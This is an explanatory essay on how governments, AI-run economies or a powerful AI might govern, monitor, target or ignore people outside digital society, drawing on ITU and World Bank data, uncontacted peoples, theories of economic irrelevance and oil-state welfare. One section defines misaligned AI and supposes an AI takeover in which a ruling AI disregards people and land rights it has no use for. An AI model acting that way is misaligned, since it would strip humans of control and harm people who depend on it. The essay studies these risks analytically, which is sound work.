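# Would advanced AI govern, monitor or ignore people who live outside digital society?

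## Who lives outside digital society, and what could AI do about them?

In rich countries, most institutions now reach people through connected computer systems. Wages arrive by bank transfer, an entry in a government database establishes who someone is, and a claim for a benefit starts with an online form. *Digitally integrated society* is the part of the world whose work, payments, identity and public services run this way. Artificial intelligence learns mostly from that society's data and is used mostly within it. Billions of people live wholly or partly outside it. They include a farmer who cannot afford a data plan, a market trader who has no identity card and whose phone is in a cousin's name, and a family of hunter-gatherers in the western Amazon who cover their tracks with leaves. People outside have different reasons for being there and leave different traces. These differences matter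 a good deal for what a government with powerful AI, or an AI with powers of its own, could do to them or for them.

### Three populations of very unequal size

By far the largest group outside digital society is offline because they lack money, skills or a signal. The standard count comes from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) estimates that 2 billion people are offline and 6.3 billion, or 76 per cent of humanity, use the internet. Income explains most of the pattern. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with only 32 per cent in low-income ones. Internet use is also lower among rural people (63 per cent) than city dwellers (82 per cent), and somewhat lower among women than men.

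The number of people offline is falling, though not very fast. ITU's revised estimate for 2025 was 2.1 billion people, or 26 per cent of the world, and the share is now 24 per cent. The number fell by perhaps 100 to 150 million in a year, but the published figures are too rounded for a more precise estimate. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reported more than 240 million new users in 2025, but population growth offsets part of any such gain. ITU also revises its past figures with each edition, so headline numbers from different years are not directly comparable. At the present pace, everyone would be online around 2040 or a little later. The pace will probably slow, because the people still offline are increasingly those for whom a connection costs most. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs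 6.1 per cent of national income per head, three times the usual affordability target.

Satellite internet has had a limited effect on who is offline. Services such as SpaceX's Starlink link a small dish directly to satellites in low orbit, so a village with a solar panel can connect without a tower or cable. But the ITU estimates that 97 per cent of humanity already lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. The remaining 3 per cent are roughly 250 million people, so even if all of them are offline, missing coverage accounts for only about one offline person in eight. The rest are offline because of price, lack of a handset, limited literacy or lack of interest, and a satellite dish usually costs more than a phone plan.

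Satellite internet has abruptly connected places that phone towers never reached. Marubo villages in Brazil's Javari Valley, days by river from the nearest town, have had Starlink since 2023, and Brazilian environmental agents have found Starlink dishes at illegal gold mines on Yanomami land. According to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a global survey by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, Indigenous organisations use the new connections to publicise invasions of their territory and lobby governments. Some of the Marubo's neighbours are among the most isolated people on Earth, so people inside and outside digital society can now live in neighbouring villages in the same forest.

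Being online is different from being on record. A person is *legible* when an institution or machine holds a record of them in a standard form that it can read, compare and act on. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from just over 1 billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. A much larger number, 2.9 billion, lack access to a digital identity that works for online transactions. An earlier edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* estimated that 850 million people had no official ID and at least 1.1 billion had no digital record of their identity. Presumably, then, some 250 million held a paper document that no computer could check.

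People with few records overlap with people who are offline, partly because a lack of ID can stop someone from getting a phone connection. In World Bank surveys, 41 per cent of adults without ID said they could not buy a SIM card. But some people who are offline do leave records. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, far more than use the internet. A phone that never goes online still leaves call logs with the operator, and often mobile-money payments too, so its owner is offline in ITU's count but fairly legible in practice. The trader with the borrowed SIM, by contrast, watches videos every evening but has almost no records under her own name. Neither the ITU's figures nor the World Bank's show how many people are in her position.

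The smallest population is people who refuse or avoid contact. Survival International counts at least 196 "uncontacted" Indigenous peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil and about 95 per cent in the Amazon; the others live in the dry forest of the Chaco, in Indonesia and West Papua, and on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. "Uncontacted" is a loose term. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* (2013) points out that many of these peoples, or their ancestors, did have contact with outsiders, usually violent, and withdrew because of it. Most know that the outside world exists, and many own metal tools that they traded for, took or found.

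To reach the figure of 196, Survival's researchers added a group to the better-known ones only if they had well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources, or evidence that a government had verified. They also followed each country's way of counting. Brazil lists its uncontacted Yanomami as eight groups, while Peru's Mashco Piro, scattered over an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica, count as one people. The total therefore mixes groups and peoples, and counting groups throughout would give a higher number. Survival estimated "at least 70" in 2000 and attributes the increase to better documentation. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, referred to at least 50 isolated groups in lowland South America.

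Head counts of isolated people are even less certain. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights cites calculations of about 10,000 people but says the true number is impossible to know. BES-Net's *Protecting the Invisible Guardians of Biodiversity and Ecosystems* gives the same 10,000 for the whole world, although the Commission was writing only about the Americas, which suggests that both are repeating one old estimate. The figure is at least plausible, since it works out at about 50 people per group and the largest known groups number in the hundreds (around 750 Mashco Piro, around 500 Hongana Manyawa in Indonesia). If it is right, there are about 200,000 offline people for every isolated person.

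Some groups refuse only certain technologies. The Amish are about 400,000 Christians living mostly in the United States, and each church district decides which technologies to allow. Many districts forbid grid electricity and car ownership but let members hire drivers or use a telephone in a shared booth. The Amish use technology sparingly, but government records still cover them thoroughly. They hold title to their farms and pay income and property taxes, and US law exempts them from Social Security on religious grounds.

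These communities differ from the 2 billion because they chose their isolation, but that choice can be hard to establish from a distance. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights describes two Tolupan communities in Honduras that were living in "semi-isolation" after people tied to the timber trade drove members off their land and burned some of their homes. The Commission judged that they were suffering exclusion, which a state has a duty to relieve, rather than living in chosen isolation, which a state has a duty to respect. An AI system whose only evidence was missing data could not distinguish exclusion from chosen isolation.

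### Governing, monitoring, targeting and ignoring

Most of what a powerful institution can do about people outside digital society falls into four kinds of action. Isolated peoples provide unusually clear examples of each, because they have so few other dealings with the state to complicate the examples.

To *govern* people is to set and enforce rules for them, or to decide what services they receive. Governing can kill people even when it is well meant. From the 1960s to the 1980s, an Indonesian state programme forcibly contacted the Hongana Manyawa of Halmahera island and moved many of them out of the forest into settlements. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), a news account of Survival's survey, says that 50 to 60 people reportedly died within two months in one resettlement area of a couple of hundred inhabitants. The programme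 described the Hongana Manyawa as "culturally backward", and in 2015 a local government representative called for more resettlement, saying they needed "a decent life".

To *monitor* people is to collect information about them, whether or not anyone acts on it. Two days after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over North Sentinel Island, home of the Sentinelese, who have driven off visitors for well over a century. The crew saw no sign that the wave had harmed the islanders. They photographed a man on the beach aiming an arrow at the helicopter, and left.

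To *target* people is to act on them deliberately because of who they are or what they might do, whether or not you wish them harm. In 1964 gunmen sent by local colonists killed at least 60 of the Juma, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, and left only a handful alive. Three years later American missionaries who had searched for years made contact with a group of the survivors, and disease followed. Survival International recounts both events through Mandeí Juma, a daughter of one of the survivors. Both the colonists and the missionaries targeted the Juma because they were Juma, though the colonists wanted them gone and the missionaries wanted to convert them.

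To *ignore* a population is to give it no weight in decisions, even when those decisions affect it. The nickel companies now digging up the Hongana Manyawa's forest have known for at least a dozen years that people live there without outside contact, according to Survival International, which is campaigning against the mine. One of the companies, the French firm Eramet, declared in 2023 that even in vast areas like Amazonia "these populations do not really exist". Their motives hardly matter to the definition, because the mining destroys the same trees whatever anyone involved thinks of the Hongana Manyawa. Survival has also forecast that almost half of all uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years, but Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay he could not endorse that claim for lack of information.

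So ignoring people is not the same as leaving them alone, and it can take effort. Survival International reports that officials under Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro conspired to suppress evidence of an uncontacted group in the Ituna Itatá territory so that cattle ranchers could have the land. A government that does this works to keep a people out of its records, because a documented people would have rights that stood in the way.

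The four can also combine, and the combination most relevant to AI is close monitoring without government. Near the headwaters of the Envira River, on the border of Brazil and Peru, isolated farming peoples clear gardens in the forest. *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* reports that Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, has flown over their villages since at least 1998, and that the villagers shoot arrows at the aircraft or run for cover. Satellites now do some of this monitoring without the noise of aircraft. Walker and colleagues followed the gardens of eight isolated groups in satellite images spanning 10 to 14 years. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) used cleared area and detected fires to judge whether such populations were growing.

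Over the same years, the stated policy of Brazil, Colombia and Peru was to leave isolated groups uncontacted except in emergencies. Outside scientists may therefore have a fair idea of how many hectares a village cultivates while no official knows the name of anyone who lives there. That information is enough to decide where to ban logging, but paying someone a pension requires knowing who they are.

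### Three actors whose behaviour need not match

"What would AI do about these people?" is at least three questions, because "AI" can mean a tool, an administrative system or a ruler.

Today AI is mostly a tool of states and companies. People decide what to use it for, and it makes some tasks cheaper, such as scanning satellite images for clearings, matching faces and sorting applications for aid. States and companies have to worry about their reputations, customers, courts and sometimes voters, and outsiders can use that to influence them. In 2024 the German chemical company BASF dropped out of a $2.6 billion nickel and cobalt refining project in Halmahera after meetings with Survival International, whose supporters had sent more than 20,000 protest emails about mining there. Survival credits its own campaign, though commercial reasons may also have played a part.

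This matters most for isolated peoples, who cannot argue their own case. As the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights notes, they take no part in elections or hearings, and nobody can consult them about a mine without making the contact they refuse. Any protection they have comes from neighbours, officials and strangers who choose to give it. An offline farmer in a democracy is much better placed because she can vote and her nephew in the city can complain on her behalf.

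An economy and bureaucracy run largely by AI could exclude people without records even if nobody decided to exclude them. Discussions of this prospect usually assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the economically valuable work that people do. Software would then assess claims, set prices, grant leases and direct deliveries. Humans might still be nominally in charge, but they would rarely look at individual cases. If a relief scheme paid only into verified accounts, a herder without one would receive neither money nor a rejection letter to appeal against. AGI could also weaken the reasons that rulers and firms now have to care about people as workers, taxpayers or customers. This is the core of the argument that some populations will become irrelevant before anyone thinks of targeting them.

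The remaining possibility is an AI that holds power itself. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their aims line by line, so a system may learn aims that resemble the intended ones but lead it to act in ways the developers didn't want in unfamiliar conditions. A *misaligned AI* is one whose aims differ seriously from those its developers intended, and an *AI takeover* would be misaligned systems gaining effectively all power over human affairs. An AI ruler need not hate people or want to govern them. It would have no voters or customers, and a people's legal right to its land would restrain it only if its aims included respect for that right.

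A Brazilian government with better AI might watch one of the garden villages on the upper Envira more closely and catch loggers sooner. Under a different president, it might find the village more efficiently and then discard the record. An automated land registry with no entry for the village could lease the land to the highest bidder without anyone realizing there were villagers to consider. What a misaligned AI would do there depends on whether it had a use for the forest, which the villagers' decision to stay offline would not affect.

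## Why might AI make some populations irrelevant?

*Irrelevance* is the condition of people whose labour, custom, votes and resistance no longer matter to those who hold power. Nobody has to wish such people harm. Governments build schools and clinics partly because they want skilled taxpayers and healthy soldiers, and the fear is that a government with good enough AI could stop building them at no cost to itself. Writers who share this fear differ a good deal in emphasis, but their argument comes down to three premises:

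1. Governments and companies attend to people mainly because those people supply something they need (labour, custom, taxes, soldiers or votes) or could threaten them.
2. AI, helped by robots, will supply those things or make them unnecessary.
3. Once governments and companies stop needing people, they stop attending to them, unless someone in power cares about them anyway or wants the land they live on.

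If all three premises hold, large populations will mostly be ignored. The premises describe incentives, so they are a better guide to the pressures on governments than to what any particular government will do. They also don't specify how many people become irrelevant. In some versions only the poor and unconnected do, and in others nearly everyone does, including the well-paid people who now use AI at work. In the second case, the city relatives and officials who might have spoken up for an offline farmer lose their influence too.

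### An older worry than AI

In *Materials for an exploratory theory of the network society* (2000), the sociologist Manuel Castells argued that global firms and financial markets were linking up whatever they valued anywhere in the world and discarding the people and territories they did not value. He divided workers into "self-programmable" labour, which can retrain as technology changes, and "generic" labour, which an employer can replace with machines or cheaper workers abroad. He placed a "growing planet of the irrelevant" below both groups, connected to the global economy mainly through crime.

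On Castells's account, a population can become irrelevant simply because investment goes elsewhere, even if nobody replaces its workers. He held that information technology had caused no mass unemployment, and he attributed underemployment in poor countries partly to their having too little of the technology. He also thought determined public policy could correct the trend. His account involves companies and investors using computers as tools, and it doesn't require machines to make decisions.

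The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied the worry to AI in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He wrote that the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were carried out by people who were vital to the economy but lacked political power. People whose work nobody wants can't exert pressure by going on strike, as miners can. He concluded that "it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation." In a speech to the World Economic Forum, published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), he went further and called irrelevance "much worse" than exploitation. He warned of a "useless class", meaning people who are useless to the economic and political system, though not to their friends and families.

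The claim about struggle seems right to me when applied to bargaining power, but which condition is worse depends on whom you ask.

Many isolated peoples in the Amazon withdrew because outsiders wanted something from them, and being of no use to outsiders has since given them a kind of protection. Harari's comparison fits people who want what the wider system provides, such as wages, clinics and a say in government.

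Harari expects AI to keep obeying its human masters, so in his version a human elite holds power. He also points out that the technologies that make billions of people economically irrelevant might make them easier to monitor and control. A government could therefore lose interest in people's welfare and still watch them. He fears that AI wealth will collect in a few hubs while other countries go bankrupt or become "data colonies", controlled by foreigners who hold their data. An offline village produces little data, so even these foreigners would have little to gain from controlling it.

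### What states and companies need people for

Harari says little about why the powerful look after anyone. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies care about people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they affect who stays in power, whether by voting or by threatening to revolt. They argue that AGI would remove the economic reason and weaken the political one.

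*The Intelligence Curse* compares AGI to oil. A laptop makes an analyst more productive, but the employer still needs the analyst. The paper argues that AGI would be more like an oil field. It would take immense capital to develop, a few organisations would control it, and it would bring in revenue without most people's work. A *rentier state*, one that lives mainly on income from a resource, has less reason to educate people whom it does not need to tax. The paper predicts that states living on AI revenue will have even less reason to do so, because oil, unlike AI, runs out and still needs some workers.

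Drago and Laine argue that people's preference for human workers may not protect those workers' jobs, and they give schoolteachers as an example. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher even if software taught better, but a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to fund schools. The funding for teachers could therefore disappear while the demand for them remained. Drago and Laine also propose a warning sign that the curse is taking hold, which is that tax on AI companies pushes corporate taxes' share of government revenue towards the levels that oil income reaches in resource-rich states. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

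*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from rulers' motives to whole economies and bureaucracies. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems can't run without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people, which is partly why it produces what people want. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse to shoot. If AI takes over the work, the spending decisions and the policing, both kinds of influence weaken.

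Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but lose their say over how the economy develops. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is rich by economic measures, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supply chains for human necessities are no longer worth maintaining. Either outcome can arise without an AI seizing power or even disobeying, because firms and states that delegate more to AI outcompete those that delegate less, and each decision to delegate looks sensible to whoever makes it.

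Drago and Laine worry mostly about states and companies that control AI and no longer need the public. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy and bureaucracy run by AI, in which the owners and ministers may eventually lose control too.

Two historical arguments support the idea that rulers pay attention to people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for money and soldiers. Drago and Laine give an older example, the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Once iron was used to arm whole infantries, power spread and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions change slowly, and that incentives prevail mainly in the long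 run.

These cases support the idea that rulers give people more when they come to need more of them. They are weaker evidence that rulers take things back when the need passes, since people defend the right to vote or a public school once they have it. Oil-rich states are a closer test of this, because within a generation some of them gained an income that did not depend on their people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while robots remained expensive, governments would still need farmhands, nurses and infantry, and many offline people do this kind of manual work.

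The disempowerment argument has a further difficulty when applied to people outside digital society. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's economies and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they do not say this is true in every instance. It is plainly untrue for the Hongana Manyawa, whose forest the nickel companies are digging up. Such people have never had the influence that disempowerment would take away.

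### Exclusion before replacement

A market trader with no records in her own name could lose out well before a machine can do her job. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) makes this case about the Global South, its shorthand for regions with large populations, lower incomes and little control over strategic technology.

Lechuga López and Lara call a person *economically invisible* when the systems that govern credit, procurement, insurance, logistics and policy cannot reliably observe, standardise or audit that person's identity, transactions, output quality or risk. People whom those systems can check are *machine-legible*. They hypothesise that as AI takes over the allocation of money and contracts, it will favour machine-legible people because it can only work with what it can verify, and that informal workers and small producers will then drop out through "managed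 exclusion". A refusal can also lead to further refusals, since someone who gets no loan builds up no repayment history.

The order of events is nearly the reverse of that in *The Intelligence Curse*. Office workers in digitised firms may lose their jobs early, because their work already comes in a form that AI can handle. A smallholder or bricklayer is safe from replacement until robots are cheap and reliable. But the smallholder may lose her insurance, credit and buyers in the meantime, even though her maize is worth as much as before. This version requires only that people with money rely on AI to decide where it goes, so it doesn't need the second premise.

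Lechuga López and Lara sketch three futures:

- **Location stops mattering.** AGI makes expert diagnosis, teaching and planning cheap everywhere. People in remote places get the same help as people in rich cities, and poor countries skip the slow route through industrialisation.
- **Exploitation gives way to irrelevance.** Colonial powers needed the labour of the people they ruled, and an AGI economy might not. Wealth and power gather in a few regions or a few hands. Much of the Global South is bypassed, and its remaining importance lies in land and minerals, which companies extract with few local workers.
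- **The present, intensified.** People with computing power, good infrastructure and trusted institutions get richer. Informal economies carry on but lose touch with AI-run credit, insurance and government, and exclusion comes to seem normal.

They think the last is the most plausible, and also the hardest to reverse because there is no clear moment when it happens. They expect the divide to fall between individuals more than between countries. A wealthy family in Lagos or Lima would stay connected while the poorest people in the same city would be left out. This seems an improvement on Harari's picture of whole nations falling behind.

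There is still little data to test this hypothesis. Lechuga López and Lara point to early signs in today's AI systems but do not estimate how many people have lost credit or customers this way. It is also unclear whether better AI would exclude more people or fewer. With a system that could read a photograph of a handwritten ledger, a lender might approve a trader whom a bank clerk would have turned away. Whether lenders build such a system depends on whether small loans to poor traders are profitable.

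### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living

Many economists doubt the second premise. The economics blogger Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Optimists also argue from *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, provided each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

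Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or grow 20 baskets of maize in an hour, and a farmer can translate one page or grow one basket. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to grow a basket, it could translate five pages, while the farmer could translate only one in the time she takes to grow a basket. If she grows maize and trades each basket for three pages, she gets three pages for an hour's work instead of one. The machine's owner gives up three pages for each basket instead of five. Both gain, so her labour is still useful.

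None of this determines how well she lives. If an hour of machine time costs a dollar, the machine can grow a basket for five cents, and no buyer will pay her more than that. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. It adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. A reply to another forum post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, says that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid".

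The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what would happen to pay in general. He assumes that AGI can do any valuable work given enough *compute* (computing power, along with the energy and machinery for physical tasks) and that compute keeps growing without limit. He sorts work into two kinds. Output cannot rise indefinitely unless the amount of *bottleneck* work does too, or its value climbs without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include producing food and energy, policing and science. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality or literature, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows.

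In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave some essential jobs to people. The number of people is more or less fixed, so if only humans grew food, the food supply would stay flat while everything else expanded, and growth would stop. Machines therefore have to grow food too, and from then on a farmworker's labor is worth exactly as much as the compute it saves.

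With one type of worker and only bottleneck work, Restrepo's result reduces to a short formula:

output = A × (Q + c × H)

Q is the total amount of compute, H the number of workers, c the compute needed to replace one worker, and A the output from one unit of compute. The wage is A × c, which does not depend on Q, so workers' pay stops rising. Labour's share of income is c × H / (Q + c × H), which falls towards zero as Q grows, and almost all new income goes to the owners of the compute. People in supplementary work earn even less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise their jobs would be worth automating.

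To suggest how small labour's share could get, Restrepo compares estimates of the human brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, with a speculative long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴ for all the world's computers. At that ceiling, 8 billion people would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. But he puts current computing capacity at only about 10²¹, using an estimate from 2023, while 8 billion brains come to nearly 10²⁶ even at the low figure. Computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold from that estimate to match them. The comparison is crude, because an AI may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job, but it shows that the vanishing labour share is a long-run result.

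Restrepo raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and he mostly means supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported him less cautiously, as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. His title comes from the bleaker thought that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world nobody would notice much.

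Restrepo is nonetheless fairly optimistic about absolute pay. If some workers moved into a "no-AGI zone" and produced everything as people did before, they would earn the old wage. If that wage were more than they add to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. Average wages therefore cannot fall below their old level, though particular workers may lose.

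The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo says it fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for something else. Land is the obvious example. In the maize example, when land is free, an hour's wage of five cents buys one basket, exactly what the farmer could grow for herself in that time. If a basket takes the same amount of land whoever grows it, and demand for land adds 45 cents of rent to each one, maize costs 50 cents. An hour of labour still saves only five cents of machine time, so a landless labourer must work ten hours to buy one basket. A farmer who owns her field keeps the rent and can eat as well as before.

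Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would rise in any case. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. But landless labourers don't own them, and a court may reject a family's claim to its field if that claim rests on custom. Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). As Drago and Laine summarise him, AI labour could become so plentiful that capital takes most of the returns, fixed inputs such as land could capture a growing share of output, and machines that do not need to eat could undercut people.

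For the next few years, the pressure may fall on people who do cognitive work. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Claude developer Anthropic, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster than it otherwise would. Offline people who work with their hands are not the obvious losers in that scenario, at least until robots can do their work.

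### People who already count for little

A family that grows its own food already lives in something close to Restrepo's no-AGI zone. Falling wages do not reduce the harvest it eats, and the collapse of supply chains that Kulveit and colleagues describe would hurt people in city apartments sooner. The second premise matters much less to such a family than who controls the land.

However, few offline people live entirely off their own fields. Many sell part of a crop, take seasonal work or depend on money from relatives in town. If AI lowers the pay of a nephew who does clerical work in the capital, his aunt may be unable to pay school fees, even though she has never used a computer. Public services also connect offline people to the wider economy. A government may build a village school because it wants a productive workforce, and the village's children benefit whether or not their parents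 pay income tax. If the government no longer needs that workforce, it may close the school.

Many people are already in the position that Drago and Laine fear for everyone else. According to the reply about comparative advantage, around 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished and a billion people there cannot afford a healthy diet. Demand for their labour has been too low for their wages to cover one. AI would worsen this old problem for them, while people such as accountants and programmers, whose skills have earned them a comfortable life, would lose the most status.

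The first premise seems weaker when applied to votes. An offline farmer's vote counts as much as a programmer's, however productive she is. Most people in low-income countries are offline, so a politician facing a fair election there would struggle to win while ignoring them. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue while real decisions moved to AI systems that neither voters nor politicians understood.

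A more immediate limit is that people can vote only in their own country's elections. If most AI profits arise in the United States and China, a voter in Malawi has no say over how either country taxes those profits. Her government can tax AI companies only on what they do in Malawi, which may be very little. The people with the most to gain from sharing the tax revenue would mostly not be citizens of the countries that collect it.

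Support would then have to come from people who care. Paying each of the 2 billion people offline $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, roughly 2 per cent of what the world now produces. In an economy ten times the size, it would be 0.2 per cent, so keeping everyone alive would take only a little generosity. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

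Drago and Laine are unconvinced. They argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit, and that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. Rich countries could also afford to give the poor far more help than they do today. But they do give some help to people from whom they expect neither taxes nor votes, so the first premise cannot be a complete explanation.

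Isolated peoples are the clearest exception to it. They provide no labour, spending, taxes or votes, and with a few hundred people armed with bows, they pose no threat to Brazil. Brazil still has a policy of not contacting them, because the officials and campaigners behind it think these peoples have a right to be left alone. One election can weaken this protection, as reportedly happened under Bolsonaro. Isolated peoples never had bargaining power for AI to take away. But in an AI takeover, everyone else would also depend on whether the ruler cared about people it did not need.

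## Do rulers neglect people they do not need?

Some rulers who came into oil money neglected their people, but others built generous welfare systems, which we wouldn't expect if rulers looked after people only because they needed them. Fear of revolution seems to explain a good part of the difference.

### What oil income changes

A government funded by taxes benefits when its people earn more. Suppose a school raises each pupil's lifetime earnings by $10,000 and the government takes a fifth of that in tax. It gets back $2,000 per pupil, so any schooling that costs less than that pays for itself. A government funded by oil that levies no income tax gets nothing back. It also doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, who may want a say in return for their money.

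*Rentier state theory* grew out of this observation ("rent" here means income from a resource beyond the cost of extracting it). *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* (2023), a review of the field, traces it to a 1970 study of Iran and later work on the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The early theorists argued that these countries had grown rich without becoming democratic because their rulers bought loyalty. Citizens received government jobs and handouts, paid little or no tax, and left politics alone. The political scientist Michael Ross added that oil money also pays for police and soldiers.

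A second group of scholars built mathematical models of rulers' incentives and predicted neglect instead. In their models, a ruler funded by oil gains no tax revenue from building a school, and the citizens it educates are better able to organise against him. He does best by sharing the oil money with a small circle and leaving everyone else poor.

The statistical evidence is inconclusive. Most studies found that oil income was associated with worse health and schooling, but they usually compared countries with the same GDP per head, and oil inflates GDP. This method compares a poor country that has just struck oil with one that built up its wealth and its schools over decades. A few studies that avoided this problem found that resources improved people's lives on average.

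### When oil-rich rulers provide welfare

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) tried to explain why some oil states provide generously for their people and others provide little. They argue that a ruler has a reason to win people over when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government, and that oil gives him the money to do it without taxing his allies or cutting the army. They assume that an oil-rich ruler who faces no such threat will enrich himself and provide little.

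Eibl and Hertog drew the idea from the case of Oman, which they studied using confidential British diplomatic files. Oman was poor and largely illiterate when oil was discovered in the mid-1960s. Its ruler, Sultan Said, hated debt and thought education led to rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. In his 1968 budget, he allocated 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

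By then the Sultan already faced a rebellion, which had begun in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and set out to liberate the whole country, though hunger and the growing wealth of neighbouring states motivated the ordinary fighters more than Marxism did. A second group then began organising young people in the towns of mainland Oman. When it attacked the armed forces there in 1970, the Sultan's son Qaboos and his British backers deposed the Sultan.

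Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. He continued to fund force alongside welfare, and defence and security still took 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. The government had defeated the rebels by 1976.

This is fairly good evidence that oil alone did not produce welfare, because Oman had oil revenue under both sultans. It is weaker evidence that the threat produced it, because the ruler also changed, and Qaboos had complained in private about his father's indifference before he took power. British advisers also pushed hard for development. Eibl and Hertog reply that other Arabian oil monarchies expanded welfare after similar threats, including some with no coup and no colonial power present.

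Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. The V-Dem political dataset rates the strength of movements that want to overthrow the existing system, from 0 to 4, and they counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3. For each threatened country, they used unthreatened ones to estimate how its schooling and health would have developed without the threat, fitting the estimate to the country's own earlier record. They measured the threat's effect as the gap between this estimate and what happened.

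In oil-rich countries (those with at least $500 of oil income per head), clear improvements followed threats to the central government. Over the next 15 years, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than the estimate, and access to health care and basic education became more equal. Results for primary schools were mixed. Oil-poor countries showed no consistent gain, presumably because their rulers could not afford one.

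Separatist revolts brought no consistent gain either, even in oil-rich countries. Separatists mostly want self-rule, which a national school programme does not give them, and governments often punish a rebellious region by withdrawing its services. An offline farmer can benefit from a threat in the capital without rebelling herself, since new clinics may reach her village too. But a remote minority with a purely regional grievance has much less leverage.

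The samples are small, and some comparisons rest on as few as four countries. The effect appeared with left-wing movements, which demand redistribution, but not with religious or far-right ones. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from minerals or aid, though those sums were much smaller. They did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers who have no oil. Their results support the claim that threats to rulers help people in oil states, but the claim that oil makes rulers neglectful still rests mostly on theory.

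### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. According to the comparison, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109.

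These figures don't measure the same thing, and their labels appear to be swapped. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, and child mortality normally counts deaths before the fifth. World Bank data in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* give 156.9 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, very close to the figures labelled child mortality. FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* gives 75.1 for 2010, while the figure of 109 matches deaths under five.

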